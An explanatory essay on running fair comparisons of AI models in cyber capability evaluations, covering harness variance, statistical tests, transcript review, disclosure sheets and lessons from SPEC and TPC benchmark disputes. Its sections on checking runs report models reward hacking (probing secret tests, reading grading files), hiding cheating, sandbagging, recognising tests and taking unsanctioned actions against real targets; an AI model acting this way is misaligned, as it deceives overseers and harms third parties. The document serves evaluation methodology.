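Zhang and colleagues found that the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model, but both figures include the interaction between the two. Splitting the variance in their published scores as in the example attributes about 88% to the harness, 3% to the model and 9% to the interaction. The better harnesses mostly raised all three models' scores together, which wouldn't have affected a locked comparison. But the interaction was about three times as large as the model effect, so the order of the models could change from one harness to another.

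These shares also depend on which harnesses are in the grid. Without harness 1, A leads by exactly 7 points in both remaining harnesses, so the interaction disappears. The choice of model then accounts for 75% of the variance.

Noise adds to all three variances. If reruns of each cell had a standard deviation of 3 points, noise alone would on average add 1.5 to the model variance and 3 each to the harness and interaction variances. Nearly all of the 1.8 for the model could then be noise. Evaluators need at least two runs in each cell to separate the interaction from noise. Starace made three attempts at each question and fitted a statistical model that allowed for some questions being harder than others. Starace also tried three ways of handling failed runs, and the effect of the harness differed significantly between models under all three.

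### What the grid allows evaluators to report

If the evaluators named harness 1 as the common harness before testing, they can report that B scored 6 points higher than A in that harness, but they can't conclude that B is the more capable attacker. If they ran the whole grid, they should also report that A scored higher than B in the other two harnesses. A leads by 2.7 points on average, but that average weights the three harnesses equally, so the lead would mean little if most attackers used something like harness 1.

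The relevant scores for a claim about capability under strong elicitation are those from each model's best harness, 62 for A and 56 for B. A leads by 6 points, but each score is only a lower bound, and the gap is between two systems with different harnesses. None of the six scores supports a claim about safeguards, because the evaluators removed refusals before the test.

Picking each model's highest score on the test tasks also biases the reported score upward, and not always by the same amount for both models. If the six scores in the grid were the true values and each measurement had a standard error of 3 points, picking the best harness would overstate A's score by about 0.4 points on average and B's by about 1.3. The bias is larger for B because harnesses 1 and 2 are almost equally good for it, so luck has more influence on which one scores higher.

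Evaluators can avoid the bias by choosing the harness on tasks outside the test set. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR picks a harness for each new model on a small development set, fixes failures unrelated to capability, and then runs the model on a separate, larger test set.

### Reruns and pairing

METR runs each test task six times. How much this helps depends on how consistent the model is. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

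Suppose a test has 45 tasks that follow this pattern, and the model has an even chance on each of the 15 mixed ones. The standard deviation of its score between reruns would be about 4.3 points. Averaging six runs reduces that to 1.8. But the standard error of the score as an estimate of how well the model would do on other tasks of the same kind falls only from 7.5 points to 6.3, because six attempts at one server give little information about how the model would do on another. Starace therefore calculates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, keeping all the attempts at each question together.

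When two models attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task removes much of the uncertainty that comes from some tasks being harder than others. Suppose A solves 62 of 100 tasks and B solves 56:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 50 | 12 |
| A fails | 6 | 32 |

The 82 tasks on which the models agree don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the 18 on which they disagree. If the models were equally capable, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. With *b* tasks that only A solves and *c* that only B solves, the exact two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven is

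*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)] / 2ⁿ,

where *n* = *b* + *c*, *k* is the smaller of *b* and *c*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tasks from *n*. For a split of 12 to 6, *p* is 0.24, so a six-point lead on 100 tasks could easily be chance. A split of 14 to 4 would give *p* = 0.03.

Pairing still greatly reduces the standard error of the gap. It is 4.2 points when both models attempt the same 100 tasks, and would have been about 6.9 if they had attempted two different sets of 100.

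Liu and Han use McNemar's test when each side has one run. When a side has several runs, they average the results for each task and then calculate the uncertainty across tasks. They also correct for the number of comparisons, because 20 comparisons between equal systems will, on average, produce about one that looks significant at the 5% level.

### How small a gap a test can detect

Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a gap of about a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a gap of about 5 points four times in five. The smaller test is weak because two runs of one model in different harnesses disagree on only about six of the 45 tasks. Even if all six disagreements favoured the same harness, *p* would be 0.03. If there were only five, all favouring the same harness, it would be 0.06. With disagreement on about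 six tasks in 45, a test needs at least 55 tasks to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even the largest possible gap.

These figures are for comparing harnesses. Two models disagree more often than two harnesses do, on a median of 26% of the hard tasks, which adds noise. By the usual approximation, for the same four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between models, the gap would have to be about 7 points with 445 tasks and more than 20 points with 45. The six-point gap between A and B would be hard to confirm even with the larger set.

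Cyber ranges are a more extreme case, because a comparison may use only one or two of them. On AISI's range The Last Ones, the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test, which suits independent attempts on a single range, gives *p* = 0.37 for this 30-point difference. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, evaluators would need about 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

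More attempts would measure performance on this network more precisely, but a model that is better at this network may be worse at others. Counting the 32 steps of the attack as 32 tasks doesn't solve this problem, because a model that gets stuck at step 9 never attempts step 10. The number of steps completed is still more informative than a pass or a fail, as long as evaluators treat it as one observation per run. They could also start some runs from prepared positions later in the attack, so that an early obstacle doesn't hide a difference in later skills. Adding new ranges with different software and weaknesses would help more.

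A few runs are enough when the gap is very large. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If Sol had made only three attempts, chance would produce a split that extreme about once in 455 times.

Evaluators can reduce the number of reruns by concentrating them where the results are least certain. The method in *Knowing When to Stop* keeps sampling tasks whose success rates are uncertain and stops on those with precise estimates. On a 200-task evaluation with ten planned runs per task, it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. It is more conservative with weak models that rarely succeed, which suits tests of dangerous capabilities. When evaluators compare models, their stopping rule should depend only on how precise the estimates are. If they keep checking the results and stop as soon as one model has a statistically significant lead,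 they will find false leads much more often than the nominal 5%.

### Why SPEC's rule doesn't transfer

SPEC requires testers to run each program three times and report the median time, or twice and report the slower time. This works for processors because repeated times are usually close together, and neither option lets a vendor publish a single unusually fast run.

When a model can only pass or fail a task, taking the median of three runs means counting a pass if at least two succeed, and taking the slower of two means counting a pass only if both succeed. A model that breaks into a server on 30% of attempts would pass about 22% of the time under the first rule and 9% under the second. But an attacker who can try three times needs only one success, and has a 66% chance of getting it. SPEC's rules reduce the risk of overstating performance, whereas safety testers need to be more careful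 about understating it.

It is therefore better to compare models by their average success rate over all runs, and by their chance of succeeding at least once in the number of attempts a real attacker could make. SPEC's practice of fixing in advance how testers combine repeated runs is still worth keeping, because evaluators who choose between the average, the median and the best run after seeing the scores can choose which model ranks first.

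### Checking individual runs

All these calculations assume that a recorded success means the model did the task, and a recorded failure means it tried and couldn't. SPEC checks that each program gives the expected output, and Intel's faulty eqntott routine passed that check. Agents can produce misleading results in more ways, and a harness can cause or hide each of them:

| Problem | How a harness can cause it | How a harness can hide it |
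|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | It leaves grading files where the model can read them | It saves only the final answer |
| Answers found online | It allows full web access so that the model can install software | It doesn't record downloads made inside a script |
| Refusal | It leaves out the statement that the target is an authorised practice server | It records a refusal as an ordinary failure |
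| Deliberate underperformance | It reveals that this is a test with consequences | It discards the model's reasoning |
| Infrastructure fault | It cuts off a command or garbles a tool call | It returns an empty result and no error message |

### Cheating and answers found online

Correcting for reward hacking cut METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published three estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating:

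| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A comparison needs to treat cheating the same way for both models. Comparing GPT-5.4's uncorrected 13 hours with Sol's corrected 11.3 could make Sol, the newer model, look slightly weaker, when the corrected estimates are about 6 hours for GPT-5.4 and 11.3 for Sol.

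Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's capability, because the model might have solved the task without cheating if the shortcut had not been there. Excluding the runs with cheating can also distort the result. In Sol's case, it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task is better than either, provided every model gets the new version.

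Sol's methods of cheating included hiding code in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. A harness that allows only one submission would have prevented this, but it would also have removed legitimate feedback. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. It believes the harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can influence the rate. NIST recommends stating clear rules in the task prompt, partly to make comparisons between models fairer. Without clear rules, one model may avoid a shortcut that another treats as allowed.

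The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI's rates for cheating in cyber evaluations ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If every attempt had succeeded and counted as a pass, that difference alone could have produced a six-point gap between the two models' pass rates. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, so evaluators can't assume that two equally capable models cheat equally often. AISI also found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Evaluators therefore need a record of the commands a model ran as well as what it wrote.

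Whether a shortcut should count depends partly on what a real attacker could do. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, describes a task in which GPT-4o had to exploit a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with random data. The scoring program recorded a success because it checked only whether the server had gone down. Flooding a server is a real form of attack, but the run doesn't show that GPT-4o could exploit the flaw. In another CAISI test, agents found the secret answer in a configuration file that the evaluators had left accessible by mistake, so their success isn't evidence of what they could do to a real target.

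Models can also look up the answers to published tasks. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models did so in 71% of their runs, but Claude models did so in only 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen runs, 96% of those that retrieved the repair passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. If retrieving it caused the whole difference, web access raised these models' scores by about 18 percentage points and Claude's by almost nothing. The true effect may be smaller, because repairs that are easy to find may belong to easier tasks.

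Liu and Han first used the prompt to tell the models to stay offline, then enforced the restriction in the network and discarded all the earlier scores. In cyber tests, open internet access can also put outsiders at risk. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models in 2026, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

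Refusals can make equally capable models score differently. Suppose model A solves 62 of 100 tasks without refusing any, while model B solves 56 and refuses 10. B also solved 62% of the tasks it attempted. But leaving out refusals is only fair if the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest, and a model may refuse the most dangerous tasks, which may also be the hardest. If B had attempted all ten, its score could have been anywhere from 56% to 66%. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected. To support a claim about capability, they should then rerun those tasks with a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

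If a harness keeps retrying after a refusal, the final score may look normal even if the model refused four times before it complied. This is acceptable in a capability test if both models get the same number of retries, but in a safeguard test it would hide the refusals that evaluators were trying to measure.

Statistics can't reveal deliberate underperformance, because a model that fails on purpose every time looks like one that lacks the skill. Evaluators can look for odd patterns, such as a model that solves hard tasks but fails easier ones that need the same skills. They can also read the model's reasoning, if the harness saves it. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and saw substantial awareness of the test environment.

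Removing every clue that a model is being tested is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite measures to prevent this. Evaluators can still remove obvious clues, such as a tool called "submit_flag", and run both models again. If only one model's score rises, that model may have been holding back, or it may have found the old tool confusing. An unchanged score doesn't prove honest effort, because the model may have recognised the test in some other way.

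### Infrastructure faults

Evaluators should score runs that fail because of the model or its harness, and exclude runs that fail because of the testing equipment. Liu and Han follow this rule by counting runs that reach their limit on steps, time, context or output, and leaving out runs interrupted by an infrastructure fault. The cause of a failure isn't always clear, since a slow server can make a model run out of time. On the hard tasks, Qwen3.8-27B had a shorter time limit in OpenCode than in Claude Code, and some of its OpenCode runs reached that limit. When Liu and Han reran it with the longer limit, it passed 32 of 89 attempts, compared with 31 of 89 before, so the shorter limit had made almost no difference.

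Faults can shift a comparison in either direction. The software error in Starace's study spoiled attempts mainly in the two planning harnesses. Excluding those attempts doubled the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's scores in different harnesses on the harder questions. On the easier questions, it reduced the gap from 13 points to 3, because Opus had done best there in the harness that the error didn't affect. Starace also repeated the analysis using only questions for which every combination of model and harness had at least one completed attempt. This matters because excluding spoiled attempts can leave one model with an easier set of questions.

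Evaluators also have to restart interrupted runs without favouring any model. Starace's software reran attempts that had crashed or never started, but not those that had ended in a wrong answer. If people decide case by case, they may look harder for an excuse to rerun a model they expected to do well. Longer runs also have more time to crash, so if evaluators drop crashed runs without repeating them, they lose more runs from a model that works slowly and thoroughly.

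A run is also invalid if a fault leaves the task unsolvable. CyberScoop reports that AISI accidentally gave a model a cyber task that a configuration error had made impossible, and that the model persistently tried to cheat. Scoring the run as a failure would understate the model's skill, but the transcript is still evidence of how the model behaves when it is stuck.

### Reading enough transcripts

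Finding these problems takes a lot of reading. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals, faulty tool use and distinctive ways models failed. Some transcripts of AISI's tests run to dozens of pages. NIST warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. If a model cheats in 2% of its runs, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no examples.

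METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens. About 1,000 runs should take a day, but they usually take one or two weeks with restarts and repairs.

When comparing two models, evaluators should review every success that could change which model is ahead, and check failures for refusals and faults. They should apply the same rules to both models, preferably without knowing which model produced each transcript. If they examine model A's successes closely but accept model B's without checking, they could remove A's lead even if both models cheated equally often.

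## Disclosing the setup

Someone who sees only "62% against 56%" can't tell whether the team matched the harnesses, reran the models and read the transcripts carefully. Buyers had the same doubt about database vendors' results, so the TPC made each vendor publish a full disclosure report explaining how it obtained its result.

### A database result with 300 pages attached

In December 2008 Fujitsu published a result on TPC-C, a benchmark that models a company taking orders, collecting payments, delivering goods and checking its stock. Fujitsu's *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2008) begins by reporting that the system processed 2,382,032 new orders per minute and cost $8,950,005 over three years, or $3.76 for each order per minute.

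Fujitsu next gives the configuration. The database server had 32 processors, 2 terabytes of memory and 3,840 fast disks, with 99 smaller machines between it and 1,936,000 simulated users. Fujitsu also names the database's edition and release, the operating system's version, and the software that connected the server to the smaller machines.

The price list gives a part number, unit price, quantity and seller for each component, down to 99 power cords at $11 each. At list price, the parts and three years of maintenance come to about $17.9 million, and discounts take off half. The TPC doesn't allow individually negotiated discounts, so another customer should be able to buy the system at the same price.

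Readers can use some of the figures to check others. Fujitsu reports 636,339,216 transactions in a measurement period of 120 minutes and says 44.94% of them were new orders. That is about 2.38 million new orders per minute, which matches the headline figure. The headline figure doesn't show response times. Fujitsu reports that 90% of new orders finished within 1.6 seconds, but the slowest took almost 21 seconds.

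The appendices take up most of the document. According to the table of contents, the source code for the client machines and the server fills 89 pages, and the "system tunables", the adjustable settings of the hardware and software, fill 87. The appendices also include the scripts that simulated the users, the code that built the database, and the sellers' price quotes. A letter from the auditor, Francois Raab of InfoSizing, begins on page 312.

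Few buyers would have read 87 pages of settings, and hardly any could have assembled a $9 million system to check the result, but a rival's engineers knew what to look for and had a reason to look. The contents list also has headings for emulated components and operator intervention. Both would be useful in an AI report, since a reader should know if software simulated a human user or an engineer restarted a stuck tool during a run.

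### What SPEC asks of a tester

SPEC relies less on documentation and more on results being repeatable. Under its 2026 rules, a published result counts as a declaration that others can obtain the same performance, allowing for small differences between runs. Fujitsu, by contrast, explicitly does not promise that customers will match its figure.

SPEC requires testers to describe all conditions relevant to performance so that others can repeat the test. The components they use must be available to ordinary customers under names those customers would recognise, and must come with documentation and support. SPEC's example of an unacceptable component is a compiler that exists only inside the vendor's company, has only a code name and often generates incorrect code.

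SPEC also requires testers to describe their tuning options in a flags file. The description should give specialists enough detail to reproduce the result, and help ordinary users understand how the tester got it and whether the same method might help with other programs. For a harness, a line such as "context limit: 150,000" may be enough for specialists. Other readers need to know that the harness replaces old steps with a summary when it reaches this limit, and that this matters only in long attacks.

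SPEC also allows companies to publish estimated performance, for example for a chip that is still being designed, as long as they clearly label the figure as an estimate. AI evaluators make estimates too. For example, Irregular reports that successful runs cost substantially less with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, "at assumed identical per-token pricing". Readers can tell from this label that the saving comes from using fewer tokens. An attacker's actual saving would depend on the real prices.

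The availability rule is harder to apply to dangerous capability evaluations. Evaluators often test a model because its developer has not released it yet, and the public may never get the version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. SPEC has no independent auditor. It assumes that testers are honest and relies on others being able to repeat their work. A dangerous capability result that no outsider can repeat lacks that protection, but its evaluators can at least say whether each component is available to anyone, to approved evaluators or only to the developer.

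### A disclosure sheet for a cyber evaluation

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks that a report on an AI agent include the claim, the content of the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. The tested system includes the model's reasoning setting and safeguards as well as the harness.

Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card that describes the harness itself in more detail, under seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the harness records), verification, and governance (what the agent may do). They filled one in for the most elaborate harness in their experiment. That harness allowed 50 steps of up to two minutes each, kept at most 32,000 tokens in the context, retrieved the five most relevant older steps, and could go back three checkpoints after an error.

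A separate table of model settings gives a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Such a setting is easy to leave out, but a limit on response length probably lowered one Qwen model's score in Liu and Han's study. The card's entry for tools is less helpful because it lists only "task-relevant tools" without naming them.

Neither list has a separate item for how many hours engineers spent tuning the harness for each model, or for what went differently from the plan. The sheet below combines the two lists and adds those items. The right-hand column describes an invented comparison of models A and B.

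| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the test is meant to show | Controlled comparison: A solves more attack tasks than B in one shared harness |
| Tasks | Number, source, skills and whether they are public | 100 private practice servers with planted flaws; one attempt at each |
| Models | Exact version, reasoning setting and test dates | A: 4 September version; B: 20 October version; both set to "high"; tests ran 2–13 November |
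| Harness | Name, version, main features and who can obtain it | In-house harness 3.1; compaction at 150,000 tokens; available to approved evaluators |
| Prompts | Full text, or a summary and the reason for withholding it | Same prompt for every task, with permission to attack and no hints; full text available to approved evaluators |
| Tools | Every tool, and any network access | Command line, browser and saved manuals; no internet |
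| Budget | Limits and actual use | 50 million tokens or 24 hours; average cost per attempt $31 for A and $24 for B |
| Tuning effort | Hours for each model, practice tasks and developers' advice | 60 hours of practice runs with A and 20 with B; advice from A's developer only |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and how many refusals occurred | All off; B still refused 2 tasks, which count as failures |
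| Deviations | Differences from the plan | A server fault ended 3 of B's attempts; evaluators reran all 3 |
| Validity checks | Who looked for what, and how it changed the score | Two people read every success without knowing the model; 4 of A's and 1 of B's involved cheating and count as failures |
| Result | Scores and their uncertainty | A 62%, B 56%; 95% interval for the gap from −2 to 14 points |

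The interval includes zero, so A's lead could be chance. Without the correction for cheating, A would have led by nine points instead of six. B's two refusals could have lowered its score by at most two points. Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives about $50 per success for A and $43 for B.

The entry on tuning weakens the claim most. The engineers spent three times as long on practice runs with A as with B, and only A's developer gave them advice. Both models used the same harness, but it probably suits A better. The rest of the sheet makes the comparison look fair. Because the evaluators disclosed the tuning, a reader can ask for another 40 hours of work with B, or for a test in a second harness.

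An accurate entry can still mislead. For example, two companies may each have a reasoning setting called "high" that leads their models to do very different amounts of work, so evaluators should also report how many tokens each model used. Zhang and colleagues raise the more serious problem that disclosure alone may not stop people from choosing a harness to get the result they want. A developer could try five harnesses and accurately fill in a sheet for only the one with the lowest score. Evaluators should therefore complete everything on the sheet from the claim to the planned budget before the scored runs begin, and state how many other setups they tried.

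### How much published evaluations usually disclose

Academic papers disclose far less than this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other applied fields. The audit used a language model to extract the details and had the full text of 4,766 papers.

Of those full texts, 72% described the prompting strategy, but only 18% gave the date of the test. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21% stated whether the mode was on. Among papers that tested a model that could use tools, 5.6% disclosed tool use. Gringras and Salahshoor could check every applicable setting in 3,052 papers, and only 36 papers (1.2%) disclosed them all. That share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3% for those from 2026.

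Papers also tend to report results for old models. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each paper's best model with the best one available at the time of the test, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about four points a year. For scale, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The size of that gap is uncertain because few papers give a test date. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication in the papers that don't. In the 746 papers with a usable test date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. These papers may be more careful in other ways, so that figure may not be right for the rest. The tested models were behind the frontier under every delay that Gringras and Salahshoor tried, from none to a full year.

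A separate analysis of 11,628 records supports the trend. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the average time between a model's release and the publication of a study about it rose from about four months in 2023 to a year and a half in 2026.

None of this shows how well specialist evaluators disclose their tests of dangerous capabilities. Officials who use academic papers as evidence about those capabilities could still be misled. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that in about half of the abstracts, researchers draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the model they tested. An official who reads that "AI cannot plan this laboratory procedure" may not realise that the researchers tested an old model without tools and with its reasoning switched off.

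Several small omissions can add up to a large underestimate. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings each reduce a model's performance by a tenth, and the losses multiply, only 39% is left. They acknowledge that real settings interact, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, it shows why readers may learn very little about what a model could do from a paper that discloses only its prompts.

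### How recent reports handle the difficult items

Reports by specialist evaluators from the second half of 2026 contain good examples of several entries. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute's paper on the Zero Energy range, covers the claim and the safeguards in its abstract. It states that the test concerned attack paths nobody had planted, and that results with the safeguards off don't describe the models as the public uses them.

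AISI also disclosed deviations, including the router mistake that gave the models a head start. GPT-6 Astra has 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra has 12, which could make a reader suspect that a failed run was dropped. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even if that run counted as a failure, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

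AISI's July 2026 comparison found that open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed systems on the cyber range The Last Ones. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that it had not tuned the open models for its evaluations and might slightly underestimate them. This disclosure is useful, and reporting the hours spent tuning each group of models would also help readers judge how much of the seven-month gap could come from the setup.

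The exact version of the harness matters, not just its name. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so the claim depends on the model's setup. At the same launch, OpenAI changed how Codex keeps track of earlier work in sessions too long for the context window. Compaction had already affected GPT-5.5's cyber scores, so this change could plausibly affect scores too. If evaluators tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex before the launch and GPT-6 Astra in Codex afterwards, a sheet that listed the harness only as "Codex" would not show that it had changed.

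Tests also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, has a dated change log. On 22 September OpenAI recorded that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix. Anyone comparing a later model with GPT-6 Astra can therefore see that there are two sets of results and use the one from the same version of the tests.

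OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that informed its assessment of Critical cyber capability from "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore tell which tests OpenAI used for its safety decision and hold those to a higher standard.

For some models, the developer reports no results to put on a sheet. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI notes that the developer reported no results on cyber benchmarks. CAISI ran its own tests and found the model about as capable in this area as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It gives 95% confidence intervals and describes its methods in appendices. Readers can use CAISI's results to compare the two models, but they can't check them against results from Z.ai.

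### When disclosure helps an attacker

An attacker could connect a strong published cyber harness to a model and use it, whereas nobody could do much harm with Fujitsu's 87 pages of settings. Publishing a harness saves everyone the expense of building one, which matters most to a lone attacker who could not have justified the investment. In biology, prompts and tools may contain specialist knowledge about which steps usually fail and how to recover.

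Transcripts can be even more dangerous to publish than the harness. Irregular's tests use real software with no planted flaws, and GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in it, some in widely used programs. Until the developers fix those flaws, someone could use a complete transcript of a successful run as instructions for an attack.

Publishing the tasks creates a different problem, because future models may learn the answers in training and an agent with web access may look them up. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking, before a model starts a task, whether it can already reproduce details of it. SPEC instead gives every tester the source code of its benchmarks and uses rules to restrict how they tune for it. Keeping the tasks secret protects better against memorised answers, but it prevents readers from discovering that a task is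 broken or unrealistically easy.

OpenAI makes its list of disclosures "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The exception is reasonable, but a developer could use it to hide a weak harness as easily as a strong one. Most of the sheet doesn't need the exception, because an attacker learns little from the model's version, the token limit, the hours of tuning, the number of refusals or a server fault. Many parts of a harness are already public, including all of Codex, so withholding them protects nobody. The sensitive material is mainly the specialised prompts and tools, the tasks and the transcripts. For each thing they withhold, evaluators should give the reason and name any outsider who has seen it.

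There are three ways to handle the sensitive material, and they allow different kinds of checking:

| Form of disclosure | What it allows people to verify | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Whether the stated setup supports the claim, whether the figures agree and whether two results are comparable | That the evaluators did what they describe |
| Full disclosure to an outside evaluator | The outsider can inspect the harness, read transcripts and rerun the test; the public can see who checked it and what they concluded | The outsider's skill and independence |
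| Later release | Anyone can inspect the tasks and harness, and rerun models that are still available | Every result until the release, and results for models that developers have withdrawn |

A public summary is enough for readers to spot many unfair comparisons. In the invented example, they can see the unequal tuning without reading any prompts. But they can't verify from a summary alone that a prompt contains no hints. Evaluators can supplement the summary by publishing a random sample of tasks and retiring those tasks from the test. If 20 of the 100 tasks were broken, a random sample of ten would include at least one broken task about 90% of the time. The sample has to be random because evaluators might otherwise choose their best tasks.

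Delaying release works better for some kinds of material than others. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and customers have installed the update, a transcript showing how to exploit it is much less dangerous. A harness doesn't become safe in the same way, since an attacker could combine it with a newer and more capable model. Releasing a harness once equally good ones are public would make more sense than releasing it after a fixed number of months. Some biology material may never be safe to publish, because people's vulnerability to a virus can't be patched like a software flaw.

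If the harness and tasks are released later, somebody could also edit the files before then. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the files with the original result. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file gives a different string. On release, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the files are the same. A matching hash doesn't prove that the evaluators used those files in the test, so a reader would still need records of the runs.

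Even a short delay can make disclosure too late to influence a decision. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described some of its preparations and said it would share more about its testing in the system card at launch. The card came out on release day, so outsiders who relied on it could not have challenged the evaluations beforehand.

Full disclosure to an outside evaluator can happen early enough, and it lets the evaluator test the result instead of just reading about it. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning traces when they needed them to look for deception, deliberate underperformance or awareness of being tested. To check a comparison between two companies' models, an outsider would need similar access from both. Otherwise the outsider may catch more of the cheating by the more open company's model and give that model the lower score.

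## Auditing results and settling challenges

When an outsider finds a fault in a published result, someone has to decide whether it breaks the rules and what to do about it. Vendors published the first TPC-A results in July 1990, and their rivals complained at once, but the TPC had no procedure for handling complaints. Over the next year and a half, according to Shanley, the council turned its Technical Advisory Board into a body that hears challenges from companies or the public. The board investigates and recommends a decision, then the full council debates and votes. If the council finds a significant breach, it immediately removes the result from its official list.

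### Oracle's discrete transactions

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a Massachusetts consulting firm, accused the database company Oracle of adding an option called "discrete transactions" to its software solely to inflate TPC-A scores. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and DEC had all offered results that used the option, so the charge affected much of the industry.

TPC-A repeats one short banking transaction. A general-purpose database has to handle many kinds of query, users changing the same records at the same time, and transactions that fail halfway, so it does extra work on each transaction to keep the data consistent. According to Tech Monitor's summary of Standish's report, a discrete transaction skipped many of the features that protect data integrity and so needed significantly less processing, but it kept just enough protection to run TPC-A. Standish also called the option poorly documented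 and thought that very few customers, if any, could use it in a working application.

Hal Berenson (1993) of DEC wrote in a newsgroup post, *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article*, that the option severely restricted the use of SQL, the standard database query language, and interfered with Oracle's usual way of managing simultaneous access. It was therefore unlikely to work in an application with queries much more complex than TPC-A's.

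Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, and that the rules didn't mention benchmark specials or the spirit of the TPC. Shanley thinks this defence had some merit. Berenson agreed that the results were valid, and reported that several parties had searched hard for a violation but the only challenge had failed. His employer, DEC, had interests on both sides, because it competed with Oracle in databases but also sold computers that ran Oracle's software.

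Auditors had already examined the disputed results. They could confirm that a system did everything TPC-A required, but no rule allowed them to reject an option because customers wouldn't use it.

Berenson doubted that a ban on specials would work. DEC's own database had features that helped only with large volumes of updates, and he didn't regard those as specials. He asked whether a vendor would need testimony from one customer, two or ten to prove that a feature was genuine. He thought the bigger problem was the age of the tests. Vendors had tuned their systems so thoroughly for TPC-A and TPC-B that the scores no longer helped customers tell products apart, and he wanted the TPC to retire both benchmarks.

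In September 1993, the TPC adopted Clause 0.2, which banned benchmark specials. It never formally decided whether Oracle's discrete transactions option was one. The ban took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994, and Oracle withdrew all its results by October without testing the option against the new rule. This suggests that Oracle expected to lose, though it may only have wanted to avoid more publicity over an ageing benchmark. Because the rule applied to every vendor and came with nine months' notice, the TPC didn't have to punish Oracle retroactively.

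The TPC's *TPC Benchmark C Standard Specification* (2010) contains a later version of the clause, with eight questions for judging a suspected special. On Standish's account, discrete transactions would have done badly on at least three: whether the vendor documents and supports the feature, whether restrictions limit its use outside the benchmark, and whether it exploits how narrow the test is. Another question is how many customers use the feature, but the specification sets no minimum, so Berenson's objection still applies. The TPC decides on "the clear preponderance" of the evidence. This leaves more to judgement than SPEC's 2026 rules, under which a measured gain on one independent program can be enough to clear an optimisation.

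### Approval before publication

The dispute also convinced the council that removing a bad result and fining the vendor came too late, because by then the result had hurt competitors and the TPC's own credibility. In September and December 1993 the council voted to create a group of certified auditors, who have to approve every result before the vendor submits or publicises it.

Under the TPC-C specification, an independent auditor may not gain financially from the outcome beyond the audit fee, and can't have sold the vendor performance consulting for the same benchmark. The auditor also can't have financial ties to the vendor or to the supplier of any component in the tested system. A certified auditor is one whose qualifications the TPC has reviewed and found sufficient.

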